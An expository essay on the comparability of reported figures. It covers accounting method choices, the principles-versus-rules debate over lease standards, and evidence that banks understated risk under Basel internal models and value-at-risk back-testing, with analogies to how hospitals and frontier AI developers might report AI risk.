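The choice of accounting method can change a reported figure a lot, as Volkswagen's pension losses show. But Volkswagen published the amount, so an analyst could subtract it from profit. A bank's provision for loan losses may be off by much less, yet even an expert can't correct it without the loan files. Estimates therefore probably do more damage than choices of method for readers with the time and skill to use the notes, but disclosing a choice doesn't help someone who reads only the headline profit.

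A hospital's report on its triage model involves both kinds of discretion. The hospital can choose to count admissions or incident forms, and readers can see which it chose if the report names the method. The resulting number also depends on whether nurses blame the model for particular mistakes. A rule that makes hospitals disclose their methods would tell readers very little about those judgements.

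### How to measure comparability

Counting which companies use which methods shows how much their practices differ, but not how much this matters. De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, developed a measure based on results instead. They treat a company's accounting as a way of turning economic events into financial statements, and ask whether two companies' accounting would turn the same events into similar earnings. The calculation has four steps:

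1. Take 16 quarters of a company's earnings, as a percentage of its market value, and the return on its shares in each quarter. The return stands for the economic events of that quarter.
2. Find the straight line that best predicts the company's earnings from its returns, earnings = a + b × return. Do the same for a second company.
3. Put the first company's returns into both lines. This gives the earnings that each company's accounting would be expected to produce from the same events.
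4. Average the gaps between the two predictions, ignoring their signs, and put a minus sign in front. A score of zero means the two lines agree perfectly, and a lower score means less comparability.

Suppose the first company's line is 2 + 0.1 × return and the second's is 1 + 0.2 × return. For brevity, this example uses only four quarters, in which the first company's shares returned −10%, 0%, 10% and 20%. For those returns, the first company's line predicts earnings of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the second's predicts −1%, 1%, 3% and 5%. The gaps are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which average 1, so the score is −1.

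De Franco and colleagues found that more analysts followed the companies with higher comparability scores, and that these analysts' forecasts were more accurate and closer together. This is consistent with comparable accounts being easier to use, but doesn't prove it, because a simple and steady business might both score well and be easy to forecast.

The measure's main weakness is that a company's line reflects its business as well as its accounting. A supermarket and a drug developer could use identical methods and still get very different lines, because investors value a promising drug years before it earns anything. Comparing companies within one industry reduces this problem but can't remove it.

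The measure can also give high scores for the wrong kind of similarity. If two companies understate their losses in the same way, their lines will match and they will score well. They will also score well if a common method hides a real difference between them, which the IASB would count as a failure of comparability. The Accountant's *Exploring Accounting Comparability, Impact on Financial Reporting* describes later versions of the measure that test whether companies account for different events differently.

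Fang, Iselin and Zhang (2017) use the measure to study the benefits and drawbacks of shared accounting methods. In their model, shared methods let investors learn about one company from another's accounts, but make each company's own report less precise. The benefit is smaller when the companies' fortunes already move closely together, and the loss of precision is larger when their businesses are volatile.

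Hospitals' AI systems have no share price to serve as a proxy for events, but a regulator could test reporting more directly by sending Alder and Birch the same 1,000 patient records and asking each to count the missed patients in its usual way. Since the records are the same, any gap between the two counts would come from the hospitals' methods and judgement. The test would detect honest differences in method, but a hospital that deliberately skews its figures might count more carefully when it knows that somebody will compare the results.

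## Do principles or rules keep reports more comparable?

Judgement can make two banks' provisions hard to compare, and accountants have argued for decades over whether replacing it with numbers solves the problem. A rules-based standard sets detailed tests, often with numerical thresholds, while a principles-based standard states an aim and leaves its application to judgement. Leases are a good example because American and international accountants long used almost the same test, except that the American version set a percentage where the international one used a general phrase.

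### One month off a lease

Leasing a crane for its whole working life and paying for the repairs is much like buying it on credit. Accountants therefore used to record leases that amounted to a purchase as capital leases, which put the crane and the debt on the company's balance sheet. They recorded ordinary rentals, such as a crane hired for a week, as operating leases, which appeared in the accounts only as rent. Managers often preferred an operating lease because it made the company look less indebted.

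Under the old international standard, accountants classified a lease by who bore the risks and rewards of owning the asset. A lease that ran for "the major part" of the asset's useful life was one sign that these had passed to the company using it. The old American standard instead classified a lease as a capital lease if it covered 75% or more of the asset's life.

Suppose a railway leases a locomotive that should last 20 years, for payments worth $8 million today. A 15-year lease covers exactly 75% of the locomotive's life, so the American rule puts $8 million of debt on the railway's balance sheet. A lease of 14 years and 11 months covers 74.6%, so the debt stays off the balance sheet, even though the railway uses the locomotive for only one month less. The phrase "the major part" is harder to design a lease around because it doesn't set an exact cutoff.

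Companies do seem to adjust their leases in this way. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas of how companies responded when a new American standard moved capital leases from the notes to the balance sheet. Companies that had relied heavily on capital leases cut them significantly and took on more operating leases.

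### Why rules look like the safer choice

Two accountants who know the length of a lease and the life of the leased locomotive can calculate the same percentage, but if they have to decide what counts as a "major part" of that life, one may settle on 60% and the other on 90%. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, rejected "principles-only" standards in 2002 because it feared that accountants acting in good faith would interpret similar transactions differently.

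Benston, Bromwich and Wagenhofer (2006), in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, add that managers and auditors themselves ask for rules, because a clear rule is a good defence in a lawsuit. But they also quote the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint that rules-based standards often provide "a roadmap to avoidance". Both the Commission and the FASB came to favour standards between the two types, with a stated objective and some guidance but few percentage tests.

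The case for rules is mostly about making like things look alike, but comparability as the IASB defines it also requires different things to look different. The 75% test fails on both counts. It puts the railway's two nearly identical leases in different categories, and it treats a lease of 14 years and 11 months as rent, the same as a weekend's hire. In the simple model of discretion, both problems add to the uniform method's errors, and they get worse once companies learn the threshold and write their contracts around it.

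Most standards mix principles and rules. *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"* (Cunningham, 2007) argues that neither label fairly describes a whole complex system. International accounting standards, for example, have a 30-day trigger for late loan payments, and the American standard on inventory consists largely of principles.

### Finance chiefs agreed more under the vaguer standard

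*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers worked on a case about how to classify a lease. Those who applied a less precise standard agreed with each other more than those who applied a more precise one. They were also less likely to report aggressively, meaning to choose the treatment that makes the company look better.

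This is the opposite of what supporters of rules would expect, probably because a manager whose lease covers 74.6% of an asset's life can defend the decision by pointing to a numerical rule. Without that rule, the manager has to persuade auditors and regulators that the lease really is a rental. Agoglia and colleagues found that concerns about regulators second-guessing the decision, and about showing the economic substance of the lease, helped explain the difference.

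Hunter and colleagues describe two other experiments with similar results. Psaros and Trotman asked managers whether a company should include another business in its accounts, and marginally more left it out under a rules-based standard. Peytcheva showed people a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit and gave them a financial reason to call it a rabbit. Fewer people chose the rabbit under principles than under rules when the picture was ambiguous, but the type of guideline made no difference when it was fairly clear.

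Greater agreement doesn't necessarily make accounts more comparable, though. If a vague standard makes every finance chief cautious, they may all record genuine rentals as debt, and readers couldn't tell a rental from a purchase. A better test would give each participant several leases, some much closer to a purchase than others, and check whether their answers rank the leases correctly by how close each is to a purchase.

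### The result depends on who checks

Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet. They varied whether the standard was based on principles or rules, and whether the auditor cared mainly about principles, rules or pleasing the client. The type of auditor made no difference to the managers' decisions under the rules-based standard, but under the principles-based standard, managers were least likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet when the auditor cared mainly about principles.

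Agoglia and colleagues found almost the reverse for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's financial reports. A strong committee restrained finance chiefs under the precise standard but made no difference under the vague one. Both findings can hold if auditors and committees have different powers. An auditor can hardly object to a lease that passes the 75% test, but a committee is part of the company and can refuse an accounting treatment that the rules allow. Finance chiefs may already have been cautious under the vague standard, leaving a strong committee little to restrain.

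Auditors may also respond to a vague standard by copying each other, since this could help them keep clients and win lawsuits. *How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations* (Boyle, 2024) reports an experiment in which 191 managers thought better of an audit when the auditor cited industry practice, but only if the standard was imprecise. Boyle also cites research by Kadous and Mercer in which jurors were less likely to find against auditors who had followed an industry norm under an imprecise standard.

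If companies follow a common practice, their accounts would look consistent whether or not the practice is right. Around 2005, at least 274 companies had to restate their accounts because they had misapplied lease standards in a similar way. Boyle quotes Hyatt and Reed, who explain that companies and auditors had developed a "de-facto GAAP", an unofficial set of accounting rules.

### When executives can sell their shares

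Agoglia and colleagues gave chief financial officers only short-term reasons to make the accounts look better. Hunter and colleagues repeated part of the lease experiment and also varied when the company's executives could sell the shares they received as pay. The 135 participants came from the United States, where accounting is more rules-based, and Bangladesh, which follows international standards. They had 18 years of experience on average, and more than half were chief financial officers.

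Each participant played the controller of a company whose profit was just short of what analysts expected. Classifying a lease as an operating lease would close the gap. Participants rated how they would classify it on a scale from 1, "definitely" an operating lease, to 10, "definitely" a capital lease, so a higher score means less flattering accounts.

| Test for a capital lease | Average score if executives can sell their shares at any time | Average score if they must wait five years or more |
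|---|---|---|
| The lease covers "the major part" of the asset's life | 6.93 | 5.09 |
| The lease covers 75% or more of the asset's life | 5.60 | 6.39 |

The vague standard produced more cautious accounts when executives could sell at once, as in the earlier experiments, but the precise standard produced more cautious ones when they had to wait. Hunter and colleagues suggest that participants who had to wait worried less about outside scrutiny and more about keeping long-term debt off the balance sheet, and the vague wording let them do that. Averaged over both kinds of pay, the two standards scored almost the same (6.05 and 5.99).

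The reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the evidence for each half is weaker. With 32 to 35 people in each group, the gap between the two standards is about 1.6 standard errors under either kind of pay, below the usual threshold of about 2. It's therefore fairly safe to conclude that incentives change the effect of precision, but not that precise standards are better whenever executives have to wait.

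Under the 75% rule, with shares that executives could sell at once, the standard deviation of the answers was 3.42. Picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random would give about 2.9. So experienced professionals with the same facts and the same numerical rule were split between the two ends of the scale.

This is probably because the rule depended on a judgement. The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth. Participants had to decide whether the price of the eighth year was so low that the company would almost certainly renew before they could calculate the percentage. A rule that hospitals must report any triage model that misses more than 2 patients per 1,000 could have the same problem, because it is only as precise as its definition of a missed patient.

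### What companies' accounts show

Experiments can isolate the effect of a standard, but their participants have no real job or bonus at stake. Folsom, Hribar and colleagues (2017), in *Principles-based standards and earnings attributes*, used real accounts. They measured how much principles-based standards affected each company's reports each year. Where these standards had more effect, earnings were on average more informative, more persistent from year to year and more closely linked to future cash flows.

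However, managers also used the extra discretion to manage earnings when their company was near bankruptcy, issuing shares or growing fast, or when its earnings were close to a prominent benchmark. Similarly, Cho and Krishnan (2023), in *Principles-based accounting standards and audit outcomes*, found that audit fees were lower when American companies relied more on principles, but higher when those companies also had stronger incentives to manage their earnings.

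Neither result is direct evidence about comparability. A company's earnings can predict its own cash flows well and still be hard to compare with a competitor's. A company's business also affects which kind of standard it follows, since the American standard on derivatives has many detailed rules and the one on inventory does not. A shop may have steadier earnings than a derivatives trader for reasons unrelated to accounting.

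In 2014, American and international standard-setters issued a joint standard on revenue, known in the US as ASC 606. It replaced guidelines for particular transactions and industries with a more principles-based approach. Cabán (2025), in *The Comparability Effects of Principles Based Standards*, used De Franco and colleagues' measure of comparability and found that companies' accounts became more comparable after the change, especially in industries with a lot of recurring revenue.

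This suggests that principles can keep reports comparable, but a before-and-after comparison would also reflect anything else that changed at the time. ASC 606 both made the standard less precise and gave industries that had followed separate guidelines a single approach, so comparability might have risen just as much if a single set of detailed rules had replaced the old guidelines.

Research on leases gives the most reason to doubt that a shift towards principles changes what companies report. Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, followed retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, mainly over the years when Australia and the UK moved to international standards. Neither an explicit requirement to apply a principle nor the removal of numerical tests materially increased the use of capital leases.

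Perhaps companies could design leases that counted as rentals under either wording. Accountants may also have still been thinking of the old numbers, much as companies kept their national habits under common rules. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, 26 of the 67 people who were given only the phrase "the major part" took it to mean a minimum somewhere between 70% and 80%.

Standard-setters have since mostly stopped relying on the distinction. Under lease standards issued in 2016, companies put almost every lease longer than a year on the balance sheet, so shortening a 15-year lease by a month no longer hides the debt. Schantl and Wagenhofer observe that recent standards on leases and financial instruments tend to replace a yes-or-no decision with a requirement to measure. An AI framework could similarly require every hospital to report its rate of missed patients, instead of letting each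 one decide whether its model is high-risk.

### How these results fit together

The results differ mostly because the studies cover different companies. Agoglia's and Hunter's participants had a reason to make the accounts look better, while Folsom and colleagues' average includes many companies in years when they had less reason to do so.

Suppose 90 of 100 companies have little to gain from a flattering report and the other 10 have much to gain. Under rules, every company's errors have a variance of 1, on the scale of the earlier model. Principles cut this to 0.5 for the 90 companies and raise it to 3 for the other 10. The average falls to 0.75, so a study of all 100 would find that principles improve reports. Readers would rank 80% of pairs correctly among the 90 companies, up from 75%. But they would rank only 67% correctly among the other 10, which may be the companies that investors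 most need to compare.

This is complicated by the fact that, in the experiments, a vague standard could restrain people with strong incentives. It seems to do so when they expect to have to defend their decision to someone who will look beyond the standard's wording. Otherwise, they can use the vagueness to their own advantage.

A standard's effect also depends on how easily companies can change what it covers. A railway can shorten a lease before signing it, whether the standard is principles-based or rules-based. A hospital cannot so easily change how many seriously ill patients arrive, but it can change which records it counts.

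### A test that companies must pass but cannot rely on

A standard can combine a rule with a principle. Chicago Booth Review's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* (2016) summarises Gao, Sapra and Xue's model of four parties: a company, its auditor, the body that writes the standard, and investors. The company's managers want a favourable report. They can improve their chances by tampering with the evidence they give the auditor or by winning the auditor over, which the model represents as a side payment.

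Schantl and Wagenhofer explain that a pure rule, which relies only on evidence that people can quantify, is easy to enforce but gives managers a reason to influence that evidence. A pure principle relies instead on professional judgement, which can take account of facts that nobody can quantify but is easier to distort.

The best standard in the model combines a rule with judgement. The rule prevents a favourable report when the measurable evidence is unfavourable, and the report depends on judgement otherwise. The standard should leave more to judgement when the auditor is harder to compromise and when managers lose more by tampering.

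For the railway, a 16-year lease would count as debt regardless of anyone's judgment. A lease of 14 years and 11 months would pass the test, but the auditor could still decide that it was effectively a purchase, so taking a month off the lease would no longer be a sure way to avoid counting it as debt.

The same design could have caught Birch's misleading figure. Suppose a hospital may call its triage model low-risk only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients enter its own intensive care unit within a day of a low score. Alder fails with a figure of 2, and no argument can change that. Birch passes with a figure of 0, but an assessor who noticed that Birch has no intensive care unit could still refuse the label.

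This design is hard on organisations that the rule fits badly, because judgement can overturn a pass but not a failure. Benston and colleagues want judgement to be able to work in the company's favour too, through a "true-and-fair override", which British accounting has used. Under the override, a company departs from a rule when following it would mislead readers, and discloses that it has done so. Benston and colleagues think that the more rules standards contain, the more they need such an override.

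Whether to allow an override depends largely on how well auditors resist pressure from their clients. If they resist it well, an override lets a company depart from a rule that genuinely doesn't fit its case, and readers can challenge the reasons it discloses. If they don't, companies will find reasons to depart from rules that hurt them. The one-way test is therefore the safer choice for AI reports until assessors have shown that they can resist this pressure.

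### Should AI regulation begin with principles?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A law might require developers to reduce risks to "an acceptable level" and let them work out how. Regulators and independent third parties would oversee developers closely, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently build expertise, and rules would gradually replace principles as good practice became clear.

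The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

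Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if one or more of these is wrong.

The accounting evidence casts the most doubt on the claim that regulators can judge companies' practices. In Jamal and Tan's experiment, principles worked best when the auditor was committed to them. Accounting has trained auditors and decades of past decisions about what words like "the major part" mean. AI has no settled auditing practice or body of precedent, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there were no best practices yet for testing models for dangerous capabilities. An assessor deciding whether a risk is "acceptable" may therefore have less guidance than an accountant classifying a lease.

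If Boyle is right, assessors in that position will fall back on industry norms. Since there are only a handful of frontier developers, the norm would be whatever they already do. In the case of the 274 companies with faulty lease accounts, there was at least a standard people could use to identify the errors. If every AI developer ran the same weak test, it would be harder to prove that the test fell short of an acceptable level of safety.

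Developers could also influence the later rules. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, note that a large firm may do less than it should if it expects the regulator to learn from its behaviour and set an easier requirement later. The rules that emerge over time are therefore not necessarily the ones that worked best. Accounting standards have often moved from principles to rules, as Schantl and Wagenhofer describe, partly because industries lobbied for exceptions and auditors wanted protection from lawsuits.

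Folsom and colleagues found that managers misused discretion when their companies were growing fast or issuing shares. This is another reason for caution, because many AI developers are growing fast and raising a lot of money. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight because of such incentives, but they are unsure whether the incentives are a reason to prefer rules or principles, because companies might abuse the freedom of a principle or comply with a rule to the letter and exploit its gaps.

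There is still a good argument for putting principles before rules. In the model in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgment, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2019), detailed standards help when auditors' interests differ from investors', but they also encourage a compliance mentality and give auditors less reason to become competent. If AI auditing began as a checklist, there might be nobody with the skill to notice when it was out of date. American nuclear regulators did start with detailed rules and later moved towards principles, but they had in-house experts to write the rules.

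The evidence supports starting with principles for safeguards, provided the oversight is real, but it gives much less support for starting with principles for reports. A regulator could find two developers' safety arguments adequate without being able to tell which developer's system was riskier. Schuett and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think regulators can now specify which categories of information developers should report. Developers could then choose their own safeguards and still report under the same headings, though two results under the same heading might come from different tests.

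The proposal is harder to extend to deployers, and Schuett and colleagues do not try to; they want a lighter approach for the vast majority of AI systems. A regulator might be able to put staff in the offices of a few frontier developers, but not in every hospital that uses a triage model. Without such oversight, a principle that hospitals must keep risk acceptable would leave Alder and Birch to decide for themselves what "acceptable" means, much as NIST's voluntary framework does.

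## Did banks understate risk when they modelled it themselves?

If hospitals decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, a regulator may never learn whether they judged it honestly. Bank regulators gave banks similar discretion, but the records are much better. From 2007, the Basel II rules let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and a lower estimate meant that a bank needed less capital. Researchers could later compare those estimates with whether borrowers repaid or defaulted. This is the closest available test of what deployers might do if they measured their own AI risk and benefited from a low figure.

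### How a low estimate saves capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. The probability of default is the chance that a borrower will default within the next year. The risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts toward the bank's capital requirement, which is normally 8% of the weighted amount. A €1 million loan therefore requires €80,000 of capital if its risk weight is 100%, and €52,000 if it is 65%.

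Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe three ways to set the risk weight, each of which leaves more to the bank than the one before:

| Approach | What the bank estimates | What the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | The risk weight, which is 100% for an unsecured loan to a company with no credit rating |
| Foundation | The probability of default | The share of the loan lost in a default, the amount owed at that point, and the formula for the risk weight |
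| Advanced | The probability of default, the share lost, the amount owed and the length of the loan | The formula for the risk weight |

Regulators let banks use their own risk estimates because they wanted capital requirements to match the risk of each loan. Under the earlier rules, every loan in a broad category needed the same capital, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest borrowers in the category.

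Under the formula, a bank can also save a lot of capital by slightly lowering its estimate of a safe borrower's probability of default. On an unsecured €100 loan, it needs about €1.90 of capital if it estimates that probability at 0.06%, but €6.10 at 0.53%.

### One company, two banks

Behn and colleagues studied loans in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted internal models, and these banks held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. The banks also reported default estimates for portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

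Suppose two of these banks lend to the same toolmaker in 2010. One holds the loan in an approved portfolio, so a low estimate of default risk reduces the capital it must hold. The other holds it in a portfolio still awaiting approval, so its estimate does not yet affect its capital requirement. Both banks are predicting the same event, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of the borrower's loans.

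For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected capital than when they did not. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Both banks in this comparison used their own models, so the gap shows the effect of giving them something to gain, rather than the effect of discretion alone. The averages for all the loans of the 45 banks suggest the same thing:

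| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted in the following year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated default risk on loans where their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated it on loans where the estimates didn't affect capital. The financial crisis can't explain this difference, because it affected both groups of loans and the gap persisted through the recovery. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

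The understatement also varied between banks, so it could distort rankings. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year than banks with more capital. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also gave lower estimates. A comparison of two banks' figures would therefore have reflected their need for capital as well as their borrowers' risk.

The understatement also seems to have been greatest where the formula rewarded it most. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, borrowers defaulted almost nine times as often as predicted, compared with 1.2 times in the quarter they rated riskiest. Part of this is a statistical effect, because loans that banks rate as very safe by honest mistake end up in the safest group. However, the pattern also appears when Behn and colleagues sort companies by the average of several banks' initial estimates,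 so that effect is less likely to explain all of it.

### Did the banks know?

Interest rates suggest that banks did understate risk. In the same year, they charged the same company more on loans where their reported risk estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. They would have had little reason to do that if they really thought the company was safer.

This evidence is weaker than the default estimates. The register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank may also charge a customer more because the customer has nowhere else to borrow.

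When a portfolio switched to the new rules, the risk estimates for companies already in it did not change significantly. Banks understated risk more in new lending. Among loans whose estimates affected capital, defaults exceeded predictions by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. There was no such difference among loans still under the standard approach.

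A supervisor could easily have spotted a sudden drop in the estimated risk of old loans, but a new loan had no earlier estimate to compare with. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's management. A bank can leave out such information without changing the model its supervisor approved.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud and consider several other explanations. One is that banks pushed for early approval of the portfolios where their models happened to be optimistic, but this fits poorly with the finding that the error came mainly from new loans.

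Another possible explanation for low estimates is the winner's curse. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's probability of default, and their answers range from 0.5% to 1.5%. The bank that says 0.5% will probably offer the best terms and win the loan, and only its estimate enters the register. Reported estimates would then be too low on average even though every bank was honest. But a bank that won customers through optimism should have charged them less, and these banks charged more.

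Loans under the advanced approach, which leaves more to the bank, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation approach. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models failed because supervisors would not let banks adjust them freely. If that were the cause, the advanced approach should have worked better. The comparison uses simple averages because there was too little data for the same-company test. From 2010 to 2012, however, banks understated the probability of default by more under the foundation approach, perhaps because that was the only estimate they could change under that approach.

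Supervisors may have been naive, too close to the banks, or willing to tolerate low estimates to encourage lending. Any of these could explain why nobody stopped the banks, and all are consistent with banks having shaded their risk estimates downward.

The German data are strong evidence that capital savings changed the banks' risk estimates, but weaker evidence that bankers meant to deceive. Either way, banks become harder to compare. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy, because a fine for false reporting may deter a banker who knows the figure is wrong but will do little about honest errors caused by a winner's curse.

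### Who reported the biggest falls in risk?

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) looked for the same behaviour in 115 banks from 21 countries. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell by about 2.9% of its total assets. For the average bank, this raised the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

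The fall might have happened because banks moved into safer loans, measured risk more accurately, made mistakes in their models, or deliberately chose models that gave low figures. Mariathasan and Merrouche could not observe banks' motives, so they tested what each explanation implies.

The fall was concentrated among banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. It was smaller in countries where outside auditors had stronger legal duties, and larger where supervisors had many such banks to watch. Honest modelling mistakes should not depend much on who is checking, so this pattern suggests that banks modelled risk strategically. It also fits the general model's prediction that discretion does more damage when checks are weak.

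The most worrying result is that reported risk did not rise before failure at banks using their own models, and it fell at those that also had little capital. At failing banks still using the standard approach, reported risk rose, as it should have. Banks count as failed here if they went bankrupt or if governments had to rescue, nationalise or merge them.

The evidence against a shift into safer loans is thinner. Few banks published detailed lending figures, so controlling for the type of loan left only 148 observations. In that sample, the average fall was no longer statistically significant after also controlling for differences between years, but the difference between weak and strong banks remained. Mariathasan and Merrouche do not completely rule out any of the four causes. Unlike the German averages, their results showed no larger fall under the advanced approach than under the foundation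 approach, but most banks in their sample used the advanced approach for only a small part of their lending.

### A test every trading day

A loan can take years to go bad, but a trading desk can compare its forecast with its results every day. Banks summarise their trading risk with a figure called value-at-risk, usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank reports a value-at-risk of $10 million and then loses $12 million in a day, that day counts as an exception.

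Regulators count the exceptions over about 250 trading days, a check known as back-testing. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, describe three zones. The multiplier in each one applies to the bank's value-at-risk over ten days:

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | Capital of 3 times value-at-risk |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | A multiplier between 3 and 4, and the bank must show that its model is sound |
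| 10 or more | Red | A multiplier of 4, and the regulator may suspend the model |

A year is a short time for such a test. If exceptions on different days are independent, an accurate model will leave the green zone in about 11% of years, and a bank whose losses exceed its forecast twice as often as they should will stay in the green zone in about 44% of years. If trading results follow a bell curve, that bank's reported value-at-risk is about 12% too low.

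Even when the test catches a bank understating its risk, the penalty may not cancel the gain. Suppose a bank reporting honestly would report a ten-day value-at-risk of $100 million and, with a multiplier of 3, hold $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million instead, it holds only $240 million. If regulators then raise its multiplier to 3.5, it holds $280 million, which is still less than an honest report would have required. The bank would need more than $300 million only if the multiplier rose above 3.75, though the extra scrutiny may also deter it from understating its risk.

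Begley and colleagues counted exceptions at 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 a quarter before the crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009. Their average over the whole period was 0.54, which is close to the expected rate but combines these different periods.

Volatile markets explain part of the increase, but exceptions also depended on how much the bank needed to save capital. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating value-at-risk by about 20%. Greater risk-taking alone doesn't explain the result, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher value-at-risk, not more days on which losses exceed it.

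They also compared banks on either side of the green-yellow line. A bank with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end the year in the yellow zone anyway, so it had less to lose from another exception. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. A model is unlikely to get that much worse between the third exception and the fourth. But only 24 observations came from yellow-zone banks, so the size of the jump is very uncertain.

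The link between low equity and exceptions was more than three times stronger in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. So banks' reports were least reliable when investors and regulators most needed to know which bank might fail next.

### How to get a low figure from an approved method

A bank can reduce its value-at-risk without entering a single false number. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined three choices that regulators left to 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019:

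- **Simulation method.** A bank can apply past market movements to its current portfolio, or use a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios, including some that have never happened.
- **Horizon.** It can calculate a ten-day loss directly or scale up a one-day loss.
- **Data.** It can use one year of market history, the minimum, or more.

In their most cautious estimates, value-at-risk was 10% higher with Monte Carlo simulation, 13% higher when scaled up from one day, and 50% higher with more than a year of data. The last figure is the least reliable. Only one bank changed how much history it used, so the figure comes almost entirely from comparing different banks, which may also have had different portfolios.

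Outside crises, banks that chose methods giving lower risk figures seldom had enough extra exceptions to incur a penalty. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to choose the methods that gave higher figures. But weak and strong banks used more similar models where there were more supervisors per bank, which suggests that supervision can limit this kind of choice.

These choices resemble the options that accounting standards leave open. Even if two banks disclose their methods, a reader can't put their figures on the same basis without knowing each bank's trading positions.

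Banks also revise their models. In *Banks’ Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) found that the large majority of 98 revisions at 19 banks between 2002 and 2016 implied lower capital requirements. In one estimate, having ten exceptions in the past year instead of none raised the chance of switching to a stricter model by only about 3 percentage points.

In 2013, American regulators began to require more detailed reports on trading risk. The American banks in the sample then reported lower risk and had more exceptions, so the added disclosure evidently did not make their forecasts more cautious.

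In Sizova's theoretical model, a bank that reports low risk should face a larger penalty if its investment fails than a bank that reported high risk. A flat fine for every wrong forecast would not create this difference. Sizova concludes that regulators' penalties are too weak and expects Basel III, which halves them, to make honest reporting less likely.

### Many banks, one imaginary portfolio

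Supervisors can also compare banks' methods by giving them all the same hypothetical portfolio, much as a regulator could give Alder and Birch the same patient records. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2009 with loans to governments, banks and large companies. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that the banks' answers implied a wide range of capital requirements for the same loans. They also cite a 2013 analysis by the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the Basel rules. It found that modelling choices were an important reason why banks' risk weights for trading differed.

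Exercises like these measure how much methods differ, but they can't show whether some banks are hiding risk, some are being more careful, or both. Suppose two banks both think a company has a 1% chance of default, and one adds 0.3 percentage points because its data are poor. Its estimate is 30% higher, although the two banks agree about the company. Beyer and Kund explain in *Severity over quantity* that many banks add such margins, and that European supervisors may impose one on a bank that has neglected to add its own.

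Banks may be more careful in a test than in ordinary lending, a problem that data on real loans avoid. When several American banks share one large loan, each has to estimate the risk of the same borrower. Plosser and Santos used such loans and found that banks with little capital tended to report lower risk. According to a summary by Mariathasan and colleagues, those banks' estimates also contained little information about the loan's price.

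### Figures can be too low and still rank banks correctly

None of this proves that readers would have been better off with the standard approach. Banks' average risk weights should differ if some banks make safer loans, and a fixed weight of 100% for unrated companies hides those differences.

*The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 European banks' average risk weights with a market-based measure of risk: how much the value of each bank's assets fluctuated between 2008 and 2014, as inferred from share prices and debts. The two measures had no significant relationship across all the banks, but higher risk weights went with higher market-based risk among banks that used internal models. The relationship was stronger where banks used the models more, especially for corporate loans under the advanced approach. It also held among banks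 with relatively little capital and during the financial crisis.

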